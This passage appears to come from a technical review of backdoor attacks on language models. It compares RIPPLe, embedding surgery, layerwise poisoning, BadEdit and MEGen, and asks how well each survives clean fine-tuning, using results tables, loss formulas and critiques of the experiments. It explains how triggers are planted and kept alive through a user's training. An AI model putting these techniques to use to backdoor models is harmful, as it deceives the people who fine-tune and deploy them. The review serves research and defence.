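| RIPPLe | 50.5 | 29.6 | 14.3 | 10.3 |
| Surgery only | 38.6 | 30.1 | 32.0 | 32.7 |
| Surgery with BadNet | 50.7 | 29.0 | 37.6 | 57.2 |
| RIPPLe, then surgery | 34.9 | 25.7 | 38.0 | 35.3 |
| Surgery, then RIPPLe (RIPPLES) | 63.1 | 52.8 | 50.0 | 55.8 |

BadNet fell from 100% to 39.5% with the user's own data and to 14.7% with Amazon data. Whether fine-tuning overwrites poisoned training therefore depends on how hard the user trains. Researchers who later used these methods as baselines also disagree about whether the backdoors survive. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) leaves plain rare-word poisoning out of its fine-tuning tests because that attack couldn't keep a high success rate, but reports 99.89% and 100% for RIPPLES. In *RAP* (2021), RIPPLES needed two trigger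 words per input to stay above 90% when the user fine-tuned on a different dataset.

As in the tests that changed one setting at a time, most of the drop came from the learning rate. Adding the smaller batch size took only another two points off RIPPLES. Kurita and colleagues also checked whether the cause was a mismatch in learning rates, since the attacker had trained at 2 × 10⁻⁵ and the user at 5 × 10⁻⁵. When the attacker also used the higher rate, RIPPLES scored 60.2% with SST-2 data, no better than before. With IMDb data it reached 100%, but clean accuracy was 50.9%, about chance. RIPPLES stayed at 100% when the user switched from Adam to plain gradient descent at the original learning rate.

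RIPPLe without surgery was less robust than it had appeared in the gentle tests. It did better than BadNet with SST-2 and IMDb data but worse with Yelp and Amazon data, where it scored only 4 to 8 points above a clean model. On XLNet it scored 10.5% to 15.1% under the harder settings, against 12.9% for a clean model, so almost nothing of the backdoor remained. RIPPLES scored 28.3% to 40.2%.

Toxicity detection was an exception. RIPPLES still flipped 100% of toxic texts when the attacker had the user's own data, 81.7% with Jigsaw as a substitute and 91.3% with Twitter. RIPPLe flipped between 64.2% and 66.7%, and BadNet between 49.6% and 57.1%. The toxic texts had three trigger words instead of one, which may have compensated for a weakened backdoor.

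Li and colleagues tested still higher learning rates on SST-2. BadNet and RIPPLe both fell below 50% at 7 × 10⁻⁵. At 10⁻⁴, RIPPLe scored 18.0% with the user's own data and 16.0% with IMDb as the proxy, compared with 8.9% for a clean model. They didn't test RIPPLES, the stronger version of the method, because they said surgery changes the vectors of popular words and would make the comparison unfair. Surgery reads those vectors but overwrites only the triggers' vectors.

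Kurita and colleagues suggest that a user could counter these attacks by training at a learning rate just below the point where training breaks down. However, the harder settings reduced a clean BERT's accuracy on SST-2 from 92.9% to 90.9% and a clean XLNet's from 93.9% to 85.4%, and RIPPLES still flipped at least half of the negative reviews on BERT.

### Surgery alone as a test of editing

Embedding surgery without poisoned training is an early example of pure weight editing. Under the harder settings, it produced flip rates of 30.1% to 38.6%, 24 to 32 points higher than a clean model's.

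With each of the three proxy datasets, surgery alone beat both BadNet and RIPPLe, though it led RIPPLe by only half a point on IMDb. With the user's own data, it was about level with BadNet and well behind RIPPLe. So this simple edit could outlast poisoned training when the attacker lacked the user's data, but surgery followed by RIPPLe did better than surgery alone in every case.

We can't tell from these figures how much of the edit fine-tuning erased, because there is no rate from before fine-tuning to compare them with. Surgery makes "cf" behave somewhat like "excellent", and a scathing review that contains "excellent" once is often still recognisably negative. The edit may therefore have flipped few reviews even before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning may have erased almost none of it.

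Performing surgery before RIPPLe gave 50.0% to 63.1%, compared with 25.7% to 38.0% in the reverse order. Kurita and colleagues think surgery gives RIPPLe a good starting point. Surgery afterwards presumably does damage because it discards a trigger vector that the rest of the network had learned to respond to.

The table also supports a fairer test of the penalty, which is to compare RIPPLES with BadNet plus surgery. RIPPLES was ahead by 12 points with SST-2 data, 24 with IMDb and 12 with Yelp, and behind by 1 with Amazon. This is reasonable evidence that the penalty helps when the trigger starts from a good vector. The evidence would be stronger if we knew that both methods had the same amount of training, and if each had been run several times. The only repeats on SST-2 varied the trigger's position in the text over five random seeds, and the flip rate stayed at 100%.

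### What the attacker must know in advance

RIPPLe requires the attacker to know the user's task. Shen and colleagues consider this unrealistic, and tested how well RIPPLES works when the attacker guesses the task wrong. They poisoned models with SST-2 and fine-tuned them on nine datasets. On SST-2 itself, one trigger word was enough to change the answer. The average number needed rose to 2.35 on Amazon reviews, 3.27 on Yelp and 4.03 on IMDb. It increased with the length of the texts, which average 23 words in SST-2 and 299 in IMDb.

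Text length only partly explains how many trigger insertions are needed. A Twitter dataset for abusive language needed 6.27, though its texts average only 37 words, and the two spam datasets needed about 9. Shen and colleagues consider a trigger hardly effective if it needs more than five insertions. By that standard, a backdoor made for sentiment didn't carry over to spam, and neither did their own method, which needed 6.17 and 5.02 insertions on the two spam datasets.

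The attacker must also choose a label that will exist in the user's task. RIPPLe trains the model to treat "cf" as a sign of a positive review. If the user sorts news stories into sport, business and politics, there is no positive class for the trigger to produce. Shen and colleagues avoid this by tying the trigger to a fixed representation instead of a label, but the attacker then doesn't know in advance which label the trigger will produce.

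The need for labelled data from a similar task is easier to remove. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, trained only the trigger's vector and left all other weights unchanged. Because clean text doesn't contain the trigger, the released model's outputs on clean text are unchanged, and general text from Wikipedia can replace task data. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* reports that the version trained on general text still worked on 98.94% of triggered inputs after clean fine-tuning, compared with 99.85% for the version trained on task data. The attacker still has to pick a target label.

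RIPPLe is also limited because it accounts for only one step of the user's training, which will run for thousands. Kurita and colleagues compare it to a simplified form of meta-learning, in which a developer chooses starting weights so that later training will go well. Simulating more of the user's steps would address this limit, but it would require the computation that the penalty was meant to avoid, and the attacker would still have to guess the user's settings.

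## Layerwise weight poisoning and the case for changing the lower layers

Layerwise weight poisoning, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2021, targets the layers that clean training changes least, whereas RIPPLe looks for weights at which clean training won't counteract the backdoor. Li and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mainly changes a model's upper layers. Ordinary poisoned training computes its loss from the last layer's output, so they expect the backdoor to end up mostly in those layers, where fine-tuning erases it.

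### Which layers fine-tuning changes

Several studies of BERT support the claim that fine-tuning changes the upper layers more than the lower ones. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020) compared each layer's representations of the same text before and after fine-tuning. The differences were mainly in the top layers when the new task was answering questions or judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) looked at attention, the mechanism that lets a model combine information from different words, and found the largest changes in the last two layers on every task but one. *Visualizing and Understanding the Effectiveness of BERT* (2019) reset groups of layers in a fine-tuned model to their pre-trained values and concluded that the upper layers matter more for the new task.

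How far down fine-tuning changes the model depends on the task, however. When Merchant and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to work out the grammatical relations between words, its representations began to diverge from the pre-trained model's around layer 5 of 12. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) reports that even the upper layers' representations stay close to the originals.

Most of these measurements compare the layers' outputs, not how far their weights moved. Each layer works on the output of the layer below, so small changes accumulate, and the top layers' outputs could differ most even if fine-tuning had changed every layer's weights equally. The smaller change in the lower layers' outputs still helps the attacker, because those layers keep responding to the trigger much as they did at release. But their response then has to pass through the higher layers, where the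 changes have accumulated.

The argument's other half, that ordinary poisoning puts the backdoor in the upper layers, is roughly right. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* measured how well each layer of a poisoned BERT separated triggered reviews from clean ones before any clean fine-tuning, where 50% is chance. With plain rare-word poisoning, the first three layers scored 54% to 59%, and every layer from the fifth up scored above 93%. With RIPPLES, the first five layers scored at most 62%, and the sixth scored 99%. These backdoors therefore start in the middle of the model, not just at the top. With layerwise poisoning, the first layer already scored 100%.

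### A loss at every layer

BERT puts a special classification token in front of each text, and a small classifier normally reads the label from that token's representation after the last layer. Li and colleagues apply the same classifier after every layer. They train the model so that each layer's representation gives the attacker's label when the trigger is present and the correct label when it isn't:

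L = Σᵢ [ L_P(F(Ĥᵢ), Y_T) + L_FT(F(Hᵢ), Y) ]

Here Hᵢ is the token's representation after layer i for a clean text, and Ĥᵢ is the corresponding representation for a triggered text. F is the shared classifier, Y is the correct label and Y_T is the attacker's label. The paper, including its published conference version, prints the equation with Hᵢ and Ĥᵢ swapped. Taken literally, the printed version would train the model to mislabel clean text and ignore the trigger, but the rest of the paper makes clear that the reverse is intended.

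The loss at layer i depends only on the weights up to that layer. In a 12-layer model, the first layer's weights therefore receive gradients from all 12 pairs of losses, while the last layer's receive them from only one. Ordinary poisoned training also sends gradients to the first layer, but it can reach a low loss even if only later layers learn to respond to the trigger. In layerwise poisoning, the loss at the first layer is low only if that layer already responds to the trigger.

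Sharing one classifier probably helps as well. It makes the same directions in the representation stand for the same labels at every layer, so the upper layers don't need to convert a signal from below. BERT also adds each layer's input to its output, which gives the signal a fairly direct path upwards. Li and colleagues didn't compare the shared classifier with separate ones.

They also note that an attacker could add RIPPLe's penalty to the loss at each layer, but they left it out to focus on the lower layers.

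### Results at high learning rates

Li and colleagues compared layerwise poisoning with BadNet and with RIPPLe without embedding surgery. They trained each poisoned model for five passes over the data at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The target label was "negative" for film reviews and "non-spam" for emails, and each test text contained one trigger. The user then fine-tuned each model for three passes in batches of 32, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ for reviews and 5 × 10⁻⁵ for emails. The learning rate for reviews is twice that in Kurita and colleagues' harder tests.

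The table gives the label flip rates after fine-tuning, in percent.

| User's data | Attacker's data | Clean model | BadNet | RIPPLe | Layerwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 8.9 | 12.0 | 18.0 | 56.5 |
| SST-2 | IMDb | 8.9 | 14.4 | 16.0 | 51.0 |
| IMDb | SST-2 | 8.6 | 11.0 | 11.5 | 15.0 |
| IMDb | IMDb | 8.6 | 17.7 | 24.5 | 44.0 |
| Lingspam | Lingspam | 0.7 | 82.1 | 85.2 | 81.2 |
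| Lingspam | Enron | 0.7 | 44.2 | 36.2 | 79.2 |
| Enron | Lingspam | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Enron | Enron | 0.4 | 33.6 | 20.4 | 48.4 |

The gain is clearest on SST-2. Li and colleagues don't give the success rates from before fine-tuning, but if all three backdoors started at 100% when the attacker had the user's own data, about 52% of the layerwise backdoor would have survived after subtracting the clean model's rate, compared with 10% for RIPPLe and 3% for BadNet. The SST-2 development set used for testing has only 872 reviews, about half positive, so chance could shift the layerwise backdoor's 56.5% success rate after fine-tuning by four or five points, but its lead over RIPPLe is 38 points.

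Layerwise poisoning lowered accuracy on clean reviews to 89.5%, compared with 90.4% for BadNet, 91.0% for RIPPLe and 92.5% for the clean model. One possible reason is that the clean half of the loss makes the lower layers classify sentiment earlier than they normally would.

Li and colleagues also varied the user's learning rate on SST-2. At 2 × 10⁻⁵, all the methods worked. The backdoors began to weaken at about 5 × 10⁻⁵, and BadNet and RIPPLe had fallen below 50% by 7 × 10⁻⁵. Layerwise poisoning was the most resilient up to 10⁻⁴, beyond which the model no longer learned the user's task properly. The method therefore adds little at low learning rates, and its advantage is largest at rates higher than most users would choose. Even layerwise poisoning lost nearly half its effect at 10⁻⁴, so Li and colleagues overstate their result when they say that normal fine-tuning "cannot harm the backdoors".

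The spam results depend heavily on which datasets the attacker and user have. With Lingspam for both poisoning and fine-tuning, layerwise poisoning did no better than the older methods, perhaps because fine-tuning was too short to cause much forgetting. Lingspam is small, with 2,604 training emails in one widely used version, and three passes over that many emails take only about 250 steps. When the attacker used Enron emails and the user had Lingspam, layerwise poisoning flipped 79.2% and RIPPLe 36.2%. With the datasets swapped, every method failed, and layerwise poisoning flipped only 2.4%.

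### A comparison that includes RIPPLES

These tests leave open whether layerwise poisoning survives fine-tuning better than RIPPLES, the version with embedding surgery. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022) tested both on BERT, with mixed results, in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*. When the attacker used IMDb and the user fine-tuned on SST-2, the attack success rate was 100% for RIPPLES and 90.6% for layerwise poisoning. With the datasets swapped, RIPPLES fell to 16.8% and layerwise poisoning to 61.0%.

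The experimenters fine-tuned the two models differently because they mostly followed the original papers' settings. The layerwise model had three passes in batches of 32 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, and the RIPPLES model had two passes in batches of 4 at 2 × 10⁻⁵. On IMDb's 22,500 training reviews, this comes to about 2,100 large steps for the layerwise model and 11,250 small ones for the RIPPLES model. Multiplying the steps by the learning rate gives similar upper limits on how far each weight could move, 0.21 and 0.23. Since large steps seem to do more damage than many small ones, the layerwise model probably had the harder test, which makes its lead on IMDb more impressive.

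However, the layerwise model's clean accuracy on IMDb was only 85.6%, while RIPPLES kept 93.0%. If all its mistakes favoured the attacker, it would give the target label to about 29% of the other class without any trigger, so some of the 61.0% may be ordinary error. The 61.0% is also four times the 15.0% that Li and colleagues report for the same pair of datasets. The triggers may account for part of the difference, since this comparison used multi-word triggers, which Li and colleagues found to survive slightly less well than single words on reviews but better on spam.

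With gentler fine-tuning, the choice of method makes little difference to the success rate. In *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, the user fine-tuned on SST-2 at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, and layerwise poisoning kept a 100% success rate whether the attacker had used IMDb or Yelp. RIPPLES did about as well. Layerwise poisoning again had the lowest clean accuracy of the five attacks tested, at 91.2% with IMDb and 89.7% with Yelp.

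### What survives in the lower layers

To locate the backdoor after fine-tuning, Li and colleagues took a layerwise-poisoned model that the user had fine-tuned on clean SST-2 and predicted a label from each layer's classification token. In the lower layers, the trigger still switched the prediction to the attacker's label, and predictions on clean reviews were still correct. The trigger switched the prediction less often in the top few layers.

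A second probe measured the distance between the representations of each triggered text and a copy in which a different unseen string replaced the trigger. In a model fine-tuned from clean BERT or from RIPPLe's weights, the classification token's representation hardly differed between the two texts in the lower layers. In the layerwise model, the difference appeared in the first layers and continued through the later ones.

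Both probes support the claim that clean fine-tuning leaves the lower part of the backdoor largely intact. But the user's classifier reads only the top layer, so the lower layers' response helps the attacker only if the upper layers pass it on. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the upper layers evidently didn't pass it on for many reviews, since 43.5% of the positive ones kept their correct label. Cheng and colleagues' edited facts had the same weakness.

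A probe can also detect information that the model doesn't use. Merchant and colleagues found that BERT keeps most of its information about grammar after fine-tuning, although earlier studies suggested that fine-tuned models often don't rely on grammar for their answers. A more direct test would be to replace the lower layers of the fine-tuned model with clean ones and measure how much the flip rate falls. Li and colleagues didn't try this, so their probes show where a response to the trigger remains but not how much it contributes to the final label.

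A smaller difference near the top also doesn't always mean a weaker backdoor. In *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, the layerwise model's last layer separated triggered from clean reviews with a score of 86%, down from 100% in the lower layers, yet the attack worked on every triggered review. Many triggered reviews probably looked like ordinary reviews with the attacker's label there. The drop in flip rate in the first probe is therefore better evidence of damage than any change in distance.

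### Other explanations for the gain

Layerwise poisoning changes more than the backdoor's location. It trains 12 layers to recognise the trigger separately, so the model may end up with several partial copies of the backdoor, and fine-tuning would have to disable enough of them. The extra losses may also leave the model with a lower backdoor loss at release, and Zhan and colleagues found that a lower loss helped backdoors survive in coding agents. An experimenter could separate these effects from the effect of location by adding the extra losses only to the upper layers or only to the lower ones and comparing the results, but Li and colleagues tested only the full set of losses.

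Part of the backdoor may also be in the trigger's own vector. The vocabulary table is below the first layer, so it receives gradients from all the added losses, and clean fine-tuning does not change a rare trigger's entry. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* also tested the attack by Yang and colleagues that trains only this vector on task data. The first layer of the attacked model separated triggered from clean reviews with a score of 99.9%, although the attacker had not changed any of that layer's weights. A strong response in the lower layers therefore does not prove that their weights hold the backdoor.

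### Limits of the method

As Li and colleagues define it, the loss needs a classification token at every layer and a classifier that chooses from a short list of labels. BERT provides both when a user fine-tunes it as a classifier. A generative model normally has neither, because it predicts the next token from a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. To adapt the loss, an attacker would have to decide which token position to use at each layer and what output that position should lead to.

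As with RIPPLe, the attacker must also know the user's task and have suitable data. Li and colleagues suggest that unlabelled text could replace task data, as it did for Yang and colleagues, but they don't test this. The assumption is still common. Luong and Chen, who cite layerwise poisoning among the attacks they want to counter, built their poisoned models from proxy data with a similar mix of labels. Li and colleagues also tested only two tasks, both simple classification. Fine-tuning on a task like grammatical analysis, which changes BERT from about the fifth layer up, would leave fewer layers close to their released state.

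Long texts weaken the backdoor too. Li and colleagues attribute their poor results on IMDb to length, since its reviews average 230 words, compared with 10 in SST-2. Cui, Yuan and colleagues instead attribute the erasure of most backdoors on IMDb to the size of the dataset, which in their version has about three times as many training examples as SST-2. But Li and colleagues appear to have used the standard version of SST-2, which has 67,349 examples and is larger than IMDb. Their backdoors were still weaker on IMDb, which favours length over the number of examples as the explanation. Length can't be the only cause, though, because layerwise poisoning reached 44.0% on the same reviews when the attacker had also trained on IMDb.

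Inserting more triggers partly makes up for the length of the reviews. For models poisoned with SST-2 and fine-tuned on IMDb, going from one trigger per review to ten raised the flip rate from 15.0% to 55.7% with layerwise poisoning, from 11.0% to 37.0% with BadNet and from 11.5% to 17.5% with RIPPLe. Li and colleagues don't report how often ten meaningless strings change a clean model's answer, so some of the increase may not be due to a backdoor.

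## BadEdit and the case for editing weights directly

BadEdit (Li et al., 2024) edits a model's weights directly instead of training the model on poisoned examples. It treats the backdoor as a fact to store in the model and calculates the weight changes with a formula from research on correcting facts in language models. In the paper's experiments, these backdoors survived fine-tuning on clean data almost intact, while backdoors trained in with poisoned examples mostly disappeared.

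### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

A generative model like GPT-2 or Llama is a stack of blocks. Each block combines attention with a feed-forward network, which processes each position in the text separately. Model editing treats this network as a memory. Its first matrix turns the representation at a position into a key k, and its second matrix W returns a value, v = Wk. In Li and colleagues' example, "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook", the key represents "CEO of Apple" and the value leads the model to "Tim Cook".

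ROME, an editing method from 2022, changes W so that one key returns a new value. Its successor MEMIT changes many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. The difficulty is that other keys overlap with the new one, so an edit can alter unrelated memories. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MEGen*, write the compromise as a sum of two errors, which the editor makes as small as possible:

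‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖²

K₀ and V₀ are the keys and values that the layer already holds, K₁ and V₁ are the new ones, and Δ is the change to the weights W. Since W already maps K₀ to V₀, the first term reduces to ‖ΔK₀‖². This term depends on the old keys only through their covariance, C = K₀K₀ᵀ, which measures how large the keys are along each direction. The editor can therefore protect the stored key-value pairs without listing them. For BadEdit, Li and colleagues reused an existing estimate of C from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text.

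For example, suppose that keys have two components and that C has 100 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so keys from ordinary text lie almost entirely along the first direction. The editor wants to change the output for the new key (0.6, 0.8) by r. A simple update, r multiplied by the key, would also change the output for the ordinary key (1, 0) by 0.6r. The update that minimises the two errors acts almost entirely on the second direction, so it changes the output for the new key by 98% of r and the output for (1, 0) by less than 0.01% of r.

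The covariance term can keep an edit from changing the rest of the model, but that is no reason to expect the edit to survive fine-tuning. The new key still overlaps with the clean key (1, 0), so later training on the clean key disturbs an edited value as much as it would a trained one. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, AlphaEdit's edits faded despite its stricter protection against changes to the rest of the model.

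### Many keys for one trigger

A fact has a subject, such as "Barack Obama", and the editor can read the key at the subject's last word. A trigger has to work at any position in any text, and its key in the edited layers varies with the words before it.

In the two-component example, the trigger's key in another review might be (0.96, 0.28). Its overlap with the stored key is 0.8, but the edit produces only 34% of r for it. This is because most of that overlap is in the direction that ordinary text uses, and the covariance term keeps the edit out of that direction.

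BadEdit therefore takes a separate key from each of about 15 poisoned examples and finds, for each key, the value that would make the attacker's output most likely. This search is a small optimisation that adjusts the value, not the model's weights. The objective has the same form as before, with the trigger's keys and values in the second term. Because the change has to work for all the keys, it should depend mostly on what the trigger contributes to each.

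Li and colleagues found that common words made weaker triggers than rare ones. On GPT2-XL, all six rare words and phrases they tested reached at least 99.55% on SST-2 at release, while the common words "love" and "beautiful" reached 87.28% and 92.31%. They suggest that common words are difficult to tie to one output because the model has learned many uses for them. The covariance term may also contribute, because a common word's key probably lies more in the directions that the term protects.

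An edit based only on poisoned examples would also affect the same texts without the trigger. BadEdit therefore adds a second change, calculated from the original texts with their correct answers. The total is Δ = Δ_b + Δ_c, where Δ_b stores the backdoor and Δ_c reinforces the normal answers. A poisoned review and its clean version differ only in the trigger and the answer, so the combined edit ties the attacker's answer to the trigger instead of to the review.

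On GPT2-XL, the finished edit changes about 31 million of 1.5 billion weights, or 2%, all in three neighbouring layers.

### Success rates before and after fine-tuning

Li and colleagues tested whether the backdoor survived fine-tuning in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights. They fine-tuned every weight, as a user might, on the whole clean training set for each of two classification tasks, with three passes at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The attacker's label was "negative" for SST-2 and "sports" for AGNews, which sorts news stories into four topics.

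For two generation tasks, the user instruction-tuned the model on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. On CounterFact, the backdoor made the model name Hungarian as a person's mother tongue. On ConvSent, it made the model express dislike of whatever topic it was asked about.

The trained baselines were BadNet, logit anchoring, and a version of layerwise poisoning. Logit anchoring trains on poisoned examples while keeping the model's outputs on clean inputs close to the original ones. The table gives the attack success rates, in percent, before and after the user's fine-tuning.

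| Model and task | BadNet | Layerwise | Logit anchoring | BadEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, SST-2 | 73.65 → 22.17 | 91.21 → 4.78 | 54.68 → 29.26 | 100 → 100 |
| GPT2-XL, AGNews | 30.77 → 3.49 | 5.15 → 0.00 | 84.84 → 34.71 | 99.95 → 99.91 |
| GPT2-XL, CounterFact | 66.64 → 0.00 | 11.49 → 4.16 | 91.57 → 50.60 | 99.84 → 99.92 |
| GPT2-XL, ConvSent | 98.05 → 14.42 | 83.81 → 15.83 | 88.54 → 19.29 | 96.40 → 82.50 |
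| GPT-J, SST-2 | 95.02 → 0.00 | 67.88 → 1.26 | 90.13 → 43.71 | 100 → 89.34 |
| GPT-J, AGNews | 0.00 → 0.00 | 9.92 → 4.68 | 86.88 → 17.96 | 100 → 85.13 |
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 41.77 → 0.00 | 18.20 → 0.00 | 88.46 → 37.59 | 99.97 → 99.85 |
| GPT-J, ConvSent | 95.46 → 11.46 | 91.29 → 17.20 | 96.15 → 13.71 | 96.92 → 84.39 |

Ordinary error can't explain BadEdit's figures, because after the same training, models without a backdoor scored at most 0.13% on the first three tasks and at most 7.53% on ConvSent.

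The edits faded in some cases. Persistence on ConvSent was 86% for GPT2-XL and 87% for GPT-J. On the classification tasks, GPT-J lost 11 and 15 points while GPT2-XL lost almost nothing, even though GPT-J had half as many training steps because of its larger batches.

Li and colleagues say little about why the edits last. They write that a rare trigger keeps clean training from eliminating the backdoor, but they gave the trained baselines the same trigger, so its rarity can't explain the gap between the methods.

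### Baselines trained on 15 examples

The baselines in this table were trained on only the 15 or so examples that Li and colleagues used for the edit. Poisoned training normally uses thousands, and Li and colleagues suspect that the baseline models overfitted.

On clean SST-2 reviews, with no examples in the prompt, BadNet and the layerwise baseline on GPT2-XL both scored 50.92% accuracy. The development set has 444 positive reviews out of 872, which is also 50.92%, so both models probably called every clean review positive. The reviews that Li and colleagues chose for SST-2 were all positive before poisoning, so a model trained on them could reach a low loss by answering "negative" when the trigger was present and "positive" otherwise, whatever the review said.

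Clean fine-tuning contradicts the "positive otherwise" rule, because many clean reviews are negative. Unlearning it may well damage the response to the trigger, which the model learned at the same time. The edited model started with the same clean accuracy as the unmodified GPT2-XL (57.80%), so fine-tuning had no such rule to correct.

Logit anchoring supports this explanation. It used the same few examples but did less damage to clean behaviour, and its backdoors lasted longer. On SST-2, its persistence was 54% on GPT2-XL and 48% on GPT-J, compared with 30% and 0% for BadNet. Some of BadEdit's advantage may therefore come from preserving the model's normal behaviour, which a trained attack with more data might also do.

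In a separate comparison of efficiency, Li and colleagues trained the three baselines on full datasets, with half the data poisoned. All three then reached attack success rates of at least 98.72% on both classification tasks and both models, about the same as BadEdit. But the paper doesn't report the baselines' success rates after clean fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether edited backdoors survive fine-tuning better than backdoors trained on full datasets.

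The full-data baselines might have survived fine-tuning, because BadNet survived Kurita and colleagues' gentle tests on BERT when the attacker had the full SST-2 dataset. The user's learning rate and number of passes were the same as in those tests, as was the batch size for GPT2-XL. BERT is a much smaller model of a different kind, so GPT2-XL might behave differently. Harder fine-tuning weakened BadNet on BERT, but Li and colleagues didn't try a higher learning rate, so we don't know whether BadEdit would have survived it better.

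The layerwise baseline is also a weak test of the original method. Li and colleagues describe the baseline as training only the first five layers of GPT2-XL, or the first three of GPT-J, with BadNet's settings. The original layerwise poisoning method trains the whole model with a loss at every layer. The fall from 91.21% to 4.78% therefore shows that a backdoor trained into the lower layers on 15 examples is fragile, but it provides little evidence about the effect of the layer-by-layer loss.

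BadEdit's appendix varies the trigger, the number of examples, the model size and the prompt wording, but measures success only before fine-tuning. A direct test of whether editing itself makes a backdoor last longer would train only the matrices that BadEdit changes, using enough poisoned data to match the edited model's success rate and clean accuracy. Both models would then be fine-tuned in the same way. If the edited backdoor still lasted longer, neither its location nor its initial strength could explain the difference.

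### Tests on newer models

Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) repeated BadEdit on models newer than GPT2-XL (2019) and GPT-J (2021) for *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks on generative models. They report the attack success rate with and without the trigger, and either rate alone would be misleading. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, 60.69% of SST-2 reviews with the trigger got the attacker's label, but so did 48.07% of reviews without it.

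Li and colleagues treat the high rates without a trigger as a side effect of the attack. A simpler explanation is that their count includes inputs whose correct label is the target. An accurate clean model would then score about 50% on SST-2 and 25% on AGNews. In their data-poisoning tests, an unmodified Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 52.15% on the sentiment task.

The difference between the two rates gives an estimate of what the trigger did. If the trigger never changes an answer that was already the target, the share of other answers that it flipped is

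(rate with trigger − rate without) ÷ (100 − rate without)

For the 60.69% result, this gives 12.62 ÷ 51.93, or 24%. The table lists the published rates without and with the trigger, then this estimate, all in percent.

| Model | Prompt | SST-2 rates | SST-2 flipped | AGNews rates | AGNews flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) | zero-shot | 58.94, 99.54 | 99 | 27.54, 98.63 | 98 |
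| GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) | few-shot | 49.65, 98.59 | 97 | 26.94, 100 | 100 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | zero-shot | 50.96, 88.57 | 77 | 34.13, 85.86 | 79 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | few-shot | 56.85, 65.46 | 20 | 48.50, 55.42 | 13 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | zero-shot | 48.07, 60.69 | 24 | 31.73, 57.00 | 37 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | few-shot | 48.02, 71.12 | 44 | 39.52, 65.23 | 43 |

The edit still worked almost perfectly on GPT-2. On Llama-2, it flipped most answers to zero-shot prompts but few when the prompt contained solved examples. On Llama-3, it flipped fewer than half in every test. The edit had almost no effect on either Llama model in a third task, which the paper calls sentiment steering. On Llama-2 with zero-shot prompts, the rate for this task was lower with the trigger (40.52%) than without it (45.47%). It isn't clear what the task measured, because the appendix describes the third dataset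 as fact-checking, with "Hungarian" as the target.

In their 2026 survey, Li and colleagues tested BadEdit on three newer models without instruction tuning. On SST-2, the success rate was 20.7% for Llama-3.2-1B, 1.7% for Llama-3.2-3B and 10.9% for Qwen3-4B. On AGNews, it was 40.0% for Llama-3.2-3B and zero for the other two. These rates cover only inputs that the model labels correctly without the trigger and whose correct label isn't the target, which avoids the benchmark's counting problem. They conclude that editing attacks that worked on earlier models are much less effective on recent ones.

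Some of these results are hard to interpret because they don't include accuracy before the edit. After the edit, Llama-3.2-3B classified 49.9% of clean SST-2 reviews correctly and Llama-3.2-1B classified 28.7% of AGNews stories correctly, both close to chance. The edit may have damaged the models, or they may already have been poor at the tasks. Qwen3-4B gives the best evidence of resistance, since it classified 81.9% of clean reviews correctly and the trigger changed few of its answers.

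The one high figure, 40.0%, may represent very few news stories. All twelve AGNews accuracies in the survey's BadEdit results match fractions of 167, so the test set probably had 167 stories. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy of 32.3% would then mean 54 correct answers. The success rate is measured only on correctly classified stories that weren't about sport, so the trigger could have flipped at most 20 stories.

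The success rate also depended heavily on the starting weights. Li and colleagues gave some models defensive training before the edit. On SST-2, the success rate for Llama-3.2-1B was 20.7% without this training and ranged from 2.9% to 40.0% with it. The 40.0% result came after training meant to protect models against harmful fine-tuning.

None of these tests measured whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning. The BackdoorLLM benchmark includes clean fine-tuning as a defence, but applied it only to backdoors from data poisoning. The survey tested BadEdit but did not fine-tune the edited model. If BadEdit works only weakly on newer models, that would help explain why Cui and colleagues measured rates near 50% on a small Llama model both before and after fine-tuning.

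### Backdoors that change generated text

In most of BadEdit's tests, the attacker's target output is a single label or word. MEGen, the method of Qiu and colleagues, extends editing to longer outputs. The edited model still does the user's task, such as classifying a review, but adds misleading or dangerous text on a theme the attacker chose. The attack counts as a success if the response contains this text, which a clean model would almost never produce.

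MEGen also defines the key differently. It takes the key at a trigger word inside the instruction and treats that word and the words just before it as one unit. In the examples Qiu and colleagues used for the edit, the text to classify or summarise comes after the trigger. A generative model represents each word using only that word and earlier ones, so the varying text can't alter the trigger's key. This avoids much of the problem that BadEdit uses many keys to solve.

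Before fine-tuning, the backdoor in Llama-2-7B-Chat worked on nearly all triggered inputs for sentiment (SST-2) and news (AGNews) classification with zero-shot prompts. Qiu and colleagues then trained the models on the full clean datasets with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at lower precision to save memory. Afterwards, the backdoor still worked on 91.62% to 94.03% of triggered inputs on SST-2 and 94.70% to 98.20% on AGNews, depending on the number of examples used in the edit. On Baichuan2-7B-chat, fine-tuning lowered the success rate on SST-2 from 99.77% to 96.33%. The fine-tuned models classified inputs accurately, scoring about 96% to 97% on SST-2, and never produced the attacker's material without the trigger.

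These rates show that edited backdoors can influence longer text and survive a common kind of fine-tuning. But QLoRA leaves the edited weights frozen, so fine-tuning could only counteract the edit through the added adapter weights. Qiu and colleagues didn't test full fine-tuning here, or apply the same QLoRA training to a model with a trained backdoor. A trained backdoor in the frozen weights might have survived just as well.

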